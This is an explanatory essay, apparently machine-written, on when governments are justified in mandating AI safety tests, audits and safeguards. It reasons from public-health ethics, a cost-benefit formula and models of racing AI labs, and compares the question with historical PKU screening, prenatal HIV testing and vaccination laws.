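# When mandatory AI safety testing and requirements are justified

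## What a mandate is and the conditions usually set for one

A mandate is a legal duty to test a product, certify it or use a safeguard, with a penalty for not doing so. A voluntary measure may involve the same test or safeguard, but a company or person can drop it without breaking the law. Governments have long imposed mandates in medicine and product safety, such as those for childhood vaccines and car exhaust. Since 2023 they have been deciding whether to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

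The companies that build frontier models already test them. A safety test, also called an evaluation, measures whether a model can do or tends to do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, lowers the risk. Twelve companies had also published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A safety framework sets out the risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger.

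A government is therefore usually deciding whether to let these companies keep choosing their own tests and safeguards. Two arrangements from 2026 show what a mandate changes. In September, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in July, also provides for audits, but the state's attorney general can enforce that duty with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

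### The forms that compulsion can take

A legislature can choose among duties that leave a company more or less room. From mild to strong they run roughly as follows.

- The mildest is a duty to publish a safety framework. California imposed it in 2025 through Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. The company still writes the framework and chooses the tests in it.
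- A duty to report incidents adds a deadline and a recipient. In Illinois developers will have 72 hours to report certain safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- A duty to run tests removes the option of not looking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes to bring it in gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and later they would have to assess the risks before starting one, much as the builder of a nuclear plant has to present a "safety case", a documented argument that the plant is safe enough.
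- An independent audit is a check by an outside body on whether the company did what its framework or the law requires. Illinois will require one every year from 2028 of frontier developers with revenues above $500 million. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), earlier rules in California, New York and the European Union generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. California has since regulated who may carry out AI audits, but as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains, it obliges no developer to have one.
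- A law can also name the safeguard. Watermarking, which puts a hidden signal into AI-made text or pictures so that others can recognise them, is one of the subjects on which California has legislated, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. In September 2026 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a more drastic possibility in an executive order, a "kill switch" for AI that the government would verify.
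- The strongest form is approval regulation, or licensing, under which a company may not release a product until a government body agrees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* envisages approval even earlier, before the training run, on the pattern of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

The order is only rough, since a watermark may cost a company far less than a yearly audit. The duties also differ in what must exist before anyone can comply. Any company can publish the framework it has, but an auditor needs a criterion to check against, and a licensing office needs a trustworthy test and a pass mark. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing and finds technical obstacles in all of them. Even disclosure can fail if the law demands information that nobody can collect.

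### Five conditions from public health

The best-known list of conditions for a mandate comes from public health, where officials have had to defend compulsion for much longer than AI regulators have. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002) wrote it in *Public Health Ethics* for cases in which protecting the public's health conflicts with other values, such as liberty, privacy or justice. They propose that a measure has to meet all of the following conditions.

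- Effectiveness: the measure will probably protect public health. A compulsory test for a disease fails here if nobody can treat the disease or stop its spread once they have the result.
- Proportionality: the probable benefits outweigh the costs, including the loss of freedom or privacy. A disease registry collects private information so that officials can direct treatment to the right people, and the better treatment has to be worth the intrusion.
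- Necessity: no less troubling strategy would reach the goal. If payments would persuade tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment, they take priority over detaining the patients until they are cured.
- Least infringement: officials choose the least restrictive version that would still work. A clinic that has to warn people of an infection passes on only the information they need, and only to those who need it.
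- Public justification: officials give their reasons openly to those affected. A health department that quarantines a household owes the household an explanation that it could in principle accept.

The conditions justify some mandates and rule out others. Childress and colleagues regard compulsory screening of donated blood as easy to justify and HIV screening of the entire population as impossible to justify. They place a moderate burden of proof on whoever wants compulsion. Proponents need a good-faith belief, supported by reasons, that nothing milder would work, and in many contexts they need not try milder measures first. (American consumer-product law has its own statutory test for replacing a voluntary standard.) The conditions were also written with individual patients in mind, and a duty that takes a company's money and time is easier to defend than one that intrudes on a person's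 body.

Necessity has been the most disputed condition. The ten scholars acknowledge in a note that some of them thought the word too strong. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that it is the same condition as least infringement. They reason that "necessary" cannot mean "the only possible way", because most health goals can be reached in several ways and the condition would then rule out nearly everything. It has to mean that no equally effective alternative is less morally objectionable, which they argue is what least infringement already requires.

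Allen and Selgelid reject the argument that necessity selects the kind of measure, such as a tax rather than a ban, and least infringement then settles the degree. A tax of a million per cent on sugary drinks would work just as a ban does, so a large enough difference in degree becomes a difference in kind. And a 20 per cent tax that applied only in the poorest districts might be less fair than a nationwide ban, even though taxes are usually gentler. They seem to be right on the logic, but the two names are still convenient for legislators, because necessity prompts them to compare a mandate with leaving companies alone, and least infringement prompts them to compare it with a milder law.

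Their other objections matter more for AI. The principle ranks only measures that work equally well. Suppose an education campaign brings 10 units of benefit and 1 of burden, while a quarantine brings 20 of benefit and 10 of burden. The campaign has the better ratio, but the quarantine does twice as much good, and the principle doesn't determine which to choose. Nor does it help when nobody knows how well the alternatives work. Allen and Selgelid give the example of trans fat bans, which the bioethicist David Resnik wanted to postpone until there was evidence on whether education and labelling would work as well. Critics replied that people would very probably die during the wait. Allen and Selgelid conclude that neither side should carry the burden of proof by default, since losing benefits through delay also needs justification. They add that governments may combine measures with different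 aims, such as quarantine to slow an epidemic and medicines to help those already ill. An AI law can likewise include both incident reports and audits, and it makes sense to ask how much each adds.

### Why voluntary action falls short

The usual argument for compulsion starts from harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. If a model helps someone commit a serious crime, the company that released it loses some customers and perhaps a lawsuit, while strangers bear the rest of the harm. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend less on safety than the danger warrants. The focus on outsiders also answers the charge of paternalism. Childress and colleagues, following John Stuart Mill, find it very hard to justify coercing people for their own good, and much easier to justify coercing them to prevent serious risks to others.

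Competition makes the shortfall worse. A company that spends three months on tests may reach the market behind a rival that skipped them, so each may want everyone to test but be unwilling to test alone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) mathematically derives this kind of collective-action problem for a market where one provider supplies a model and other firms build products on it. When each firm acts in its own interest, the resulting investment in safety is not the level that would be best for the industry.

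Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure the two forces separately. In his model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the business of all three, and arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. In his main scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get through the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule common to all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of that difference in probability, or 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent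 instead of 75.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario, and he sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the speed he chose. The contest's importance in the result is therefore partly assumed. His finding about restraint is more useful for judging voluntary measures. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule binding all of them.

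Self-restraint is nonetheless possible in theory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose AI may exceed a slowly rising safety threshold, risking a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium (the only pattern in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and when the hazard is high, racing is no longer one. So profit-seeking companies might slow down without government intervention if the danger to themselves is great enough. But the firms in this model care only about profit, and a risk too small to slow them could still be much larger than the public would accept. One argument for compulsory disclosure in particular is that restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a time, because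 a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

### A formula for the gain

A market failure is a reason to consider a mandate. How much good the mandate would do depends on a few quantities, which a simple formula puts together:

Gain = H × (m × e_m − v × e_v) − C

H is the expected harm without the measure. Coverage is the share of people, firms or products to which the measure actually applies, and it is v without the mandate and m with it. The effect is the share of harm that the measure prevents where it applies, and it is e_v under voluntary use and e_m under the mandate. C is the added cost, including delay, in the same units as H.

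In an invented example, H is 100, half the firms already use a safeguard that prevents 80 per cent of the harm, and a law would raise coverage to 95 per cent. Voluntary use prevents 40 units of harm and the mandate would prevent 76, a gain of 36 before costs. If the safeguard prevents only 40 per cent of the harm once the law imposes it, the mandate prevents 38 units, and the gain is −2. At these levels of coverage, the safeguard's effectiveness under the law, e_m, has to reach about 0.42 for the law to break even before costs. The table gives more invented cases, all with H at 100.

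| Case | v | e_v | m | e_m | Gain before costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The law widens the use of a good safeguard | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 36 |
| Firms comply on paper only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Nearly everyone already uses it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Nearly everyone uses it badly, and the law improves it | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 40 |
| The safeguard does not work | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

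The value of e_m may fall below e_v because firms that adopt a safeguard by choice tend to believe in it, while a reluctant firm may do the least that the law accepts. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a forum essay whose author wants superintelligent AI banned until someone can prove it safe, warns that a company required to follow its own published safety framework may publish one that commits it to little. It also points out that evaluating a model does not make it safe. For a test, then, e has to cover the whole chain of events from running the test to acting on the results, because a test prevents no harm if bad results change nothing.

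Advocates of a law most easily forget the term v × e_v. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, includes a baseline among the minimum contents of a regulatory analysis, meaning an estimate of what happens to the problem if the government does nothing new. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows formally that a legal minimum no higher than what firms would do anyway leaves their investment unchanged. An overly strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market, a cost that belongs in C. The formula subtracts costs instead of dividing by them, in line with the US government's guidance to its agencies in *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, which warns that ratios of benefits to costs can mislead.

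The potential harm from advanced AI, however great, does not justify every safety rule, though people sometimes argue that it does. When H is very large, even a slight improvement is valuable, so a weak test may justify a considerable cost. But H multiplies whatever is in the brackets, so if the law makes firms replace a good practice with a poor one, a larger H makes the loss larger.

Four of the five conditions can be expressed with the formula. Effectiveness is e_m, and necessity depends on how much v × e_v already achieves. Proportionality holds when the whole expression is positive, provided that C counts lost freedom as well as money. Least infringement requires comparing the result with that of a milder law. Public justification has no term, and it may be hardest to satisfy for measures that prevent rare disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* notes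 that the burdens of prevention in general fall now, while the benefits come later and to people whom nobody can identify in advance.

### What a working technique changes

When a test or safeguard works equally well under voluntary use and under a mandate, the formula reduces to H × e × (m − v) − C, so a technique that is twice as effective doubles the benefit of wider coverage. An effective technique also makes compliance possible. Guha and colleagues call a rule technically feasible when the agreed engineering solutions it needs are available. They give watermarking as an example of a requirement that lacks such solutions. Many proposals would require it, but experts dispute whether anyone can do it reliably, particularly for text.

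Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point about his own company's research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He hoped that interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings, would lead to an "MRI for AI" that would reveal a tendency to deceive. But he opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do."

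A working safety technique can weaken the case for a mandate if companies adopt it voluntarily. They have a reason to adopt one that protects their own customers or secrets, but if it protects only strangers, adoption depends on conscience, reputation or law. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, twelve companies adopted safety frameworks by choice, and the practice then informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. Voluntary adoption can thus serve as a trial for a later law, but it can also leave that law with little to add. A working technique also doesn't settle how much compulsion to use. Childress and colleagues recall that early calls for compulsory HIV tests for pregnant women met none of their conditions, and that the argument shifted towards screening once the drug zidovudine was shown to interrupt transmission to the child.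 Even then, people disagreed over whether to require tests for women in high-risk communities or offer voluntary tests to all pregnant women.

Without a working technique, a government can still require information. Amodei proposed requiring companies to disclose their safety practices instead of requiring scans. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey likewise calls compulsory transparency the right place to start when a technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation. Disclosure prevents little harm directly, but it costs little and can improve the estimates of H and e on which a stronger law would depend. It may also slow the race between laboratories. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow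 to the coordinated pace, because none can get ahead. He concedes that real publication is late and partial, and that it also reaches foreign rivals.

Restricting the activity is the more drastic alternative. A government can cap the pace of development or forbid a use without having a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones. In Gan's model, a rule on speed reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than a rule on safety effort. Requiring every racing laboratory to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research would lower that risk only from 75 per cent to about 54. But the benefit of going slowly comes from what researchers learn in the meantime. Gan assumes that a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing, a slower pace would only lengthen the time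 spent with each dangerous model, and the total risk would rise. Restriction also delays products the most, so proportionality is hard to show unless H is very large.

A government can also fund research into the missing technique without compelling anyone. Amodei wanted more companies and universities to work on interpretability, and he also called for export controls on chips, hoping that a lead over China would give the research time to mature. This funding prevents no harm while e remains at zero. Once a technique works, companies may adopt it voluntarily, and if they don't, a legislature can require that specific technique.

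## Screening newborns for PKU and testing mothers and babies for HIV

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. The best-known rules for when it is worth doing are the ten principles that Wilson and Jungner, a British health official and a Swedish chemist, set out for the World Health Organization in 1968. For example, the disease should be an important problem with a recognisable early stage, the test should be acceptable to the public, and doctors should agree beforehand on whom to treat. Wilson and Jungner thought that an accepted treatment was perhaps the most important requirement. People who learn of a disease early but gain nothing from early treatment have to live with the knowledge for longer.

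Wilson and Jungner also wanted trials to come before screening programmes. Once doctors generally believe that early treatment works, they consider it unethical to leave some patients untreated for comparison, so nobody can run a trial to test that belief. They thought mildly raised blood pressure was approaching this point.

Even a good test makes errors, and the cut-off affects which kind is more common. In an example from Wilson and Jungner, 20 people in a group of 100 are anaemic. A strict cut-off finds 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2 healthy people, while a looser one finds 19 and wrongly flags 10. Wilson and Jungner accepted a fairly high rate of false alarms because a missed case can be a disaster for the patient. This is reasonable as long as a false alarm does little damage, which depends on what doctors do next.

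By the time they wrote, most American states already required newborns to be screened for PKU, a disease whose treatment was promising but barely tested. In the 1980s the states faced HIV. A test for it was available for nine years before any drug was proven to protect the children of infected mothers.

### The compulsory PKU test

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is an inherited disorder that affects about one baby in 11,000 to 15,000. The body cannot process phenylalanine, a component of most protein, and the excess damages the brain. Without treatment, about 90 per cent of people with PKU had an IQ below 50. In the 1950s doctors reported that a diet low in phenylalanine helped small numbers of children, but concluded that it could not undo existing damage. The diet therefore had to begin in the first weeks of life, and only testing every newborn would find the children in time. The political scientist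 Diane Paul describes what followed in *Promoting Safe and Effective Genetic Testing in the United States*, published by the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

In 1960 the microbiologist Robert Guthrie developed a cheap blood test for PKU that worked a few days after birth. The Children's Bureau, a federal agency, tried it on more than 400,000 infants in 29 states. Massachusetts made testing compulsory in 1963, and four states had such laws by the end of that year, according to *Newborn Screening for Hemoglobinopathies and Thalassemias* (2026). By 1975, 43 states had them, and about 90 per cent of newborns were being tested.

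The main argument for mandatory testing was that it would reach more babies. In 1964 Massachusetts maternity hospitals tested virtually every baby, while in 32 other states fewer than half of the hospitals had a programme. The National Association for Retarded Children, which represented parents and professionals, drafted a model law and promoted it with federal and state officials. An advertising campaign contrasted a 50-cent test with $100,000 for a lifetime of institutional care, and promised that a baby on the diet would develop as normally as any other. Paul points out that the advertisers had no evidence for this promise.

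The American Medical Association opposed the laws, as did many researchers in human metabolism, though rather quietly. One of their doubts was about the test. *Robert Guthrie and the Trials and Tribulations of Newborn Screening* recounts that a leading paediatric journal rejected Guthrie's paper and published a study that predicted many false alarms. Robert MacCready of the Massachusetts health department replied that his state had tested 50,000 newborns and confirmed 8 cases without an undue number of false positives. The first systematic assessment came only in 1974. Of the babies whose first test was positive, 5.1 per cent had classical PKU, so for each baby with it there were almost 19 without it. The programmes also missed about 10 per cent of babies with the disease.

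Less was known about the diet. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the special formula in 1958 based on experience with six patients. In 1965 a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics noted that the few children who had started treatment in their first month had all been on it for less than six years, too short a time to predict their adult intelligence. Doctors disagreed about how long the diet should last, and about whether babies with moderately raised phenylalanine needed it at all. The body needs some phenylalanine, so too strict a diet is dangerous, and there were reports of infants on the diet who died or became malnourished. Eight of nine consultants to California's health department wanted further evaluation before mass testing. MacCready answered that doctors had to treat these children to study them.

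He was partly right, since mass testing revealed that PKU was more common than doctors had thought and that some babies with high readings had harmless variants. But universal treatment also prevented the most informative experiment, much as Wilson and Jungner feared. According to Paul, a trial that withheld the diet from only seven infants would have been enough to establish its value, but no one could run it after so many claims of benefit. From 1967 the Children's Bureau instead followed 224 infants who all received the diet, in stricter or looser forms. The researchers found that the diet could produce near-normal intelligence, that an early start mattered most and that treatment should continue throughout childhood.

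Legislators were therefore right about the main effect before anyone had proved it, but they knew much less about the costs. Advocates had described a cheap diet that would end at age five or six, but most American clinics came to recommend it for life. The formula alone cost roughly $5,000 a year when Paul wrote, and many insurers refused to pay. None of the 43 states that required the test by 1975 required anyone to provide the treatment.

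The laws also did not prepare for healthy girls with PKU growing up and having children. High phenylalanine in a pregnant woman's blood harms the fetus, and if a woman with PKU has left the low-phenylalanine diet, her child's risk of intellectual disability exceeds 90 per cent. Doctors had warned of this in major journals in 1963, but some states passed their screening laws without hearings or floor debates.

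Later reviewers have mostly supported the programme. *Adverse Medical Outcomes of Early Newborn Screening Programs for Phenylketonuria* found little evidence that the early programmes killed or disabled hundreds of healthy children through needless diets, as critics had charged. One author had reported delayed development in two healthy infants given the diet, and there was unpublished evidence of four more who received it wrongly. The paper also found that nobody had done a population-based study of the early programmes, so some harm may have gone unrecorded.

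The benefit of PKU screening was probably smaller than advocates calculated. Grosse (2015), in *Showing Value in Newborn Screening*, reviewed estimates in which the ratio of savings on institutional care to the costs of screening and treatment was 1.4 to 1 in Mississippi, 15 to 1 in California and 36 to 1 in Canada. All of them compared screened children with children who were never treated. Without screening, however, doctors would still have diagnosed many children later, and late treatment did more good than analysts assumed. Among California adults whom screening had missed, the average IQ was 92 for those diagnosed at age one or two and 76 for those diagnosed between three and seven. In the previous section's formula, the analysts had set the benefit of voluntary action, v × e_v, at zero.

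Even with that correction, the mandate looks justified. The damage was severe, the test was cheap, and in most states fewer than half of hospitals had adopted it voluntarily. Screening finds fewer than 400 American babies a year, but a delay of most of a decade would have denied several thousand of them early treatment. Allen and Selgelid argue that delay also needs a justification, and their argument has some force here. The sceptics were still right about most of the details, and legislators could have met many of their objections without waiting, by paying for the diet and requiring hospitals to follow up every positive result.

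The success of PKU screening also made it easy to require worse tests. By the end of the 1960s, laboratories were using the same blood sample to look for other rare disorders, most of them less treatable than PKU. At least one, histidinemia, was harmless. In the 1970s, a committee of the National Research Council urged legislatures not to add tests just because someone pleaded for them.

### HIV testing before there was a treatment

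American regulators licensed a test for antibodies to HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, in 1985. For years afterwards, doctors could do little for a pregnant woman who tested positive. In 1989 the US Public Health Service advised women who tested positive only to consider avoiding pregnancy until more was known and not to breast-feed, according to Davis in *Appendix C Workshop I Summary*, an account of a 1998 Institute of Medicine workshop.

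People could lose their jobs, homes, insurance and friends over a positive HIV test. Those most at risk, such as gay men, drug users and their partners, already faced hostility. Surgeon General C. Everett Koop often warned that threatening policies would drive the epidemic underground. *Changing the Paradigm for HIV Testing* (Bayer and Fairchild, 2006) recounts how activists and health officials fought bitterly over the test, which led to strict rules. Doctors had to counsel patients and get their specific written consent before testing them, although they ordered most other blood tests without asking.

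In 1991 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, opposed any compulsory HIV screening of newborns or pregnant women. Newborns carry their mother's antibodies, so a positive test shows that the mother has HIV but not whether the baby does. The committee saw too little proven benefit in treating babies who had no symptoms. It also argued that legislatures are slow to revise screening laws when medicine changes. It preferred a standard of medical practice, because doctors can update it and the threat of malpractice suits helps to enforce it. It did recommend offering a voluntary test to every pregnant woman in areas where HIV was common, because drugs already delayed the disease in adults.

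The same committee supported one kind of testing that did not benefit the patient. Since the late 1980s, the federal government had been testing newborns' blood anonymously to track the spread of HIV. Mothers did not receive the results, but officials used them to see where money and doctors were needed. A test can therefore be worth running for the information even without a treatment, provided that it does not expose the people tested.

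Ronald Bayer, who studies public health ethics at Columbia University, named the special treatment of AIDS "HIV exceptionalism" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. The encyclopedia article *AIDS* describes this approach as relying on persuasion instead of coercion and regarding the rights of infected people as part of prevention. Bayer argued that it would not last because it rested in part on doctors' limited ability to treat the infection. As treatment improved, he argued, doctors and health officials would want to handle HIV like other infectious diseases, with routine testing and case reporting.

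### The zidovudine trial

The treatment that changed the argument over testing pregnant women came three years later. In the ACTG 076 trial, researchers randomly assigned women with HIV to receive either zidovudine, an antiviral drug, or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received which. Connor, Sperling and colleagues reported the results in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994). Between April 1991 and December 1993 they enrolled 477 women who were 14 to 34 weeks pregnant, had fairly healthy immune systems and had taken no antiviral drugs during the pregnancy. Women in the treatment group took zidovudine five times a day and received it intravenously during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks.

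The researchers could establish the infection status of 363 babies. HIV had infected 13 of the 180 in the zidovudine group and 40 of the 183 in the placebo group. After adjusting for babies not yet followed for the full 18 months, they estimated transmission at 8.3 per cent with zidovudine and 25.5 per cent with placebo, a reduction of about two-thirds. The margin of error for the reduction ran from 41 to 82 per cent, and even the lower figure would be a large benefit. Doctors would have to treat about six infected women to prevent one baby from being infected. The babies on zidovudine had lower haemoglobin at birth, but the difference had disappeared by 12 weeks. In a 1994 notice published by CDC, the federal disease-control agency, the Public Health Service cautioned that the result applied directly only to women like those in the trial and that the long-term risks were unknown.

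### Voluntary, compulsory or routine

Zidovudine met Wilson and Jungner's criterion that a treatment be available, but it did not settle whether testing should be compulsory. In *Screening and treating women and newborns for HIV infection* (1994), which appeared in the same month as the trial, Bayer himself argued that the conditions for compulsory screening did not yet exist for either women or newborns. The Public Health Service also favoured voluntary testing. Its July 1995 guidelines told doctors to counsel every pregnant woman about HIV and offer her a test. Officials reasoned that the demanding course of drugs required a woman's cooperation, that compulsion might keep some women away from prenatal care, and that over 90 per cent accepted the test when doctors offered it.

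The American Medical Association disagreed, and in June 1996 its delegates voted narrowly for compulsory testing of all pregnant women and newborns. They reaffirmed the policy in December. The association's representative told the 1998 workshop that the life of the newborn had been the overriding reason. The main organisations of obstetricians and paediatricians still preferred voluntary testing of mothers, though their evidence was weaker than their confidence suggests. When participants asked the paediatricians' representative for evidence that compulsion deterred women from seeking care, she said her committee had relied more on personal experience than on hard data.

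No state required pregnant women to be tested for HIV. New York instead required testing of their babies, under a June 1996 law that took effect the following February. Its sponsor, Assemblywoman Nettie Mayersohn, objected to the anonymous survey, under which hospitals sent infected babies home without telling anyone who could treat them. She considered this neglect now that a treatment was in sight, though the survey had earlier seemed a fair compromise.

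In the law's first nine months, Davis reports, New York tested more than 185,000 newborns and found 60 HIV-positive babies whose mothers had not known they were infected. The screening test cost about a dollar because laboratories added it to a panel they already ran on newborns' blood. About 1,000 samples needed a follow-up test at $50 to $100. The total comes to between $235,000 and $285,000, or less than $5,000 per baby found. Judging by these figures, most infected mothers seem to have known already. New York had separately required state-regulated clinics and hospitals to counsel pregnant women about HIV and recommend the test.

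The law's weakness was that hospitals received the results two to three weeks after birth. That was early enough to start the drugs that protect a baby against a dangerous form of pneumonia, which are given from four to six weeks, but too late for zidovudine during pregnancy and labour, and often too late for advice on breast-feeding. One mother told the workshop that nobody had counselled her about HIV while she was pregnant, and that she learned of her infection two weeks after the birth, when she was already breast-feeding. Alan Fleischman of the New York Academy of Medicine suspected that the law might even increase transmission, because an obstetrician who knows that the state will test the baby may not bother to counsel the mother. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni gave the law qualified support. He preferred voluntary tests in pregnancy, but a few women would always refuse, and he put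 the child's interests ahead of the mother's privacy.

A survey of state policies presented at the same workshop showed that the voluntary system was failing because doctors did not offer the test to enough women. Several states reported that 90 to 95 per cent of pregnant women would accept the test, but that doctors offered it to only 50 to 75 per cent, which implies that roughly 45 to 71 per cent were tested. Doctors found counselling slow, worried about alarming women at low risk and often did not know where to refer those who were infected.

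The Institute of Medicine's 1998 report, *Reducing the Odds*, proposed making the HIV test a routine part of prenatal care, with doctors telling women about the test and doing it unless they refused. Paediatricians' and obstetricians' organisations endorsed the idea in 1999. By 2004 Texas, Michigan, Tennessee and Arkansas required doctors to test pregnant women unless they refused, and another 13 states required doctors to offer the test. Bayer and Fairchild observe that this approach requires effort from women who refuse the test, whereas the old rules required it from women who accepted it. Some activists denied that women who simply did not refuse had consented.

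Using the trial's two transmission rates, we can roughly estimate how much each policy could achieve for infected women in prenatal care. The estimate assumes that infected women are offered testing and accept it as often as other women, and that everyone who tests positive takes zidovudine.

| Policy during pregnancy | Women tested | Infected babies per 100 infected mothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
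| No testing | 0% | 25.5 |
| Voluntary, at the rates in the state survey | 45–71% | 13–18 |
| Routine, if 5–10% refuse | 90–95% | 9–10 |
| Compulsory, if no one avoids care | 100% | 8.3 |

The table leaves out New York's newborn test because it came too late to prevent transmission before or during birth. Compared with routine testing, compulsory testing would prevent infection in only one or two more babies per 100 infected mothers, and only if it kept no women away from prenatal care. If it drove away more women than would have refused a routine test, it would lead to more infections than it prevented. Rani Lewis of the National Medical Association, which represents physicians of colour, added that women who refuse the test are also the most likely to refuse treatment, so the gain would be even smaller.

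In one American cohort of infected mothers, transmission fell, as the table implies it would, from 19 per cent among babies born up to the beginning of March 1994 to 8 per cent among those born later. The share of mothers who took zidovudine in pregnancy rose from 22 to 89 per cent. Across the United States, AIDS diagnoses in newborns fell by about 43 per cent between 1992 and 1996, but the decline began before the trial's results were reported, so the trial cannot explain all of it. Having a treatment did not raise testing everywhere. Kevin De Cock and Anne Johnson reported in 1998, in *From exceptionalism to normalisation*, that fewer than 20 per cent of infected pregnant women in London had been diagnosed by the time they gave birth.

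Congress had also passed a law in 1996 that would have put conditions on states' federal AIDS grants, worth more than $500 million in 1998, if newborn HIV testing became routine nationally. To keep the money, a state would have had to halve its rate of new AIDS cases from mother-to-child transmission, test 95 per cent of women who had at least two early prenatal visits, or require tests for newborns whose mothers had not been tested. CancerNetwork reported that the health secretary, Donna Shalala, found newborn testing was not routine because only New York and Connecticut required it. The condition therefore never took effect. Its design was still better than simply ordering states to test babies, because a state that prevented infections in its own way could have kept the money.

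### How far the lesson carries

The two diseases suggest that treatment is close to a precondition for compelling a test on an individual, but not a sufficient reason. Treatment made HIV testing much more valuable, but it also gave women a strong reason to accept the test, so compulsion would add less. A law could add much more for PKU, because hospitals were not testing even though a treatment was in sight. The HIV figures also point to a failure by hospitals and doctors, since few women were refusing the test. Requiring doctors to offer it addressed that failure without overriding anyone's consent, and Bayer and Fairchild noted that this requirement met little opposition.

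A company that builds AI is more like the hospital than the patient. It has no body for the state to intrude on and faces nothing like the stigma that a positive HIV test brought in 1990. Its trade secrets deserve some protection, but less than a patient's privacy does. Most of the arguments that defeated compulsory HIV tests therefore have little force against compulsory AI tests. As in medical screening, though, a positive result needs some remedy, even if that is only withholding the model.

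Better safeguards might do less to encourage AI companies to test voluntarily than zidovudine did for pregnant women. A pregnant woman who accepts an HIV test is protecting her own child, whereas a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities is largely protecting strangers.

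## Vaccination requirements

A vaccine protects both the child who receives it and the people that child might otherwise infect, so parents who refuse it expose strangers to some of the risk. Governments have required vaccination for much longer than they have required newborn tests. Bavaria made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1807, Denmark in 1810 and Sweden in 1814. England followed in 1853, and public vaccinations of babies rose from an average of about 181,000 a year to 409,000 in 1854. These figures come from the footnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the ruling on which American vaccine laws still rest.

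### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

In February 1902, smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. State law allowed a local board of health to order vaccination when it thought this necessary for public safety, if it offered the vaccine free. An adult who refused had to pay five dollars. The board ordered vaccination for everyone who had not been vaccinated since March 1897. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused. He said that a childhood vaccination had caused him long and severe suffering and that his son had reacted similarly. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the jury convicted him.

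Jacobson's lawyers told the Supreme Court that 34 states had no compulsory vaccination law and suffered no more from smallpox than the others. They added that attempts to enforce vaccination had led to riots in Brazil in 1904. Opponents of vaccine mandates still argue that voluntary vaccination works as well and that compulsion provokes resistance.

The Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that nobody has a right to use "his person or his property" regardless of the injury to others. Some doctors doubted the vaccine, but he held that choosing between medical theories was a task for legislators. He included some of the evidence in a footnote, such as figures from an 1870–71 epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz, where smallpox infected 1.8 per cent of vaccinated inhabitants and 46 per cent of those who had neither been vaccinated nor had the disease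 before.

Harlan also wrote that judges can strike down a health law that has no "real or substantial relation" to public health, or that plainly invades a constitutional right. They can step in when officials apply a law arbitrarily or go far beyond what safety reasonably requires. He presumed that the vaccination law did not apply to an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous, since forcing such a person to be vaccinated would be "cruel and inhuman in the last degree".

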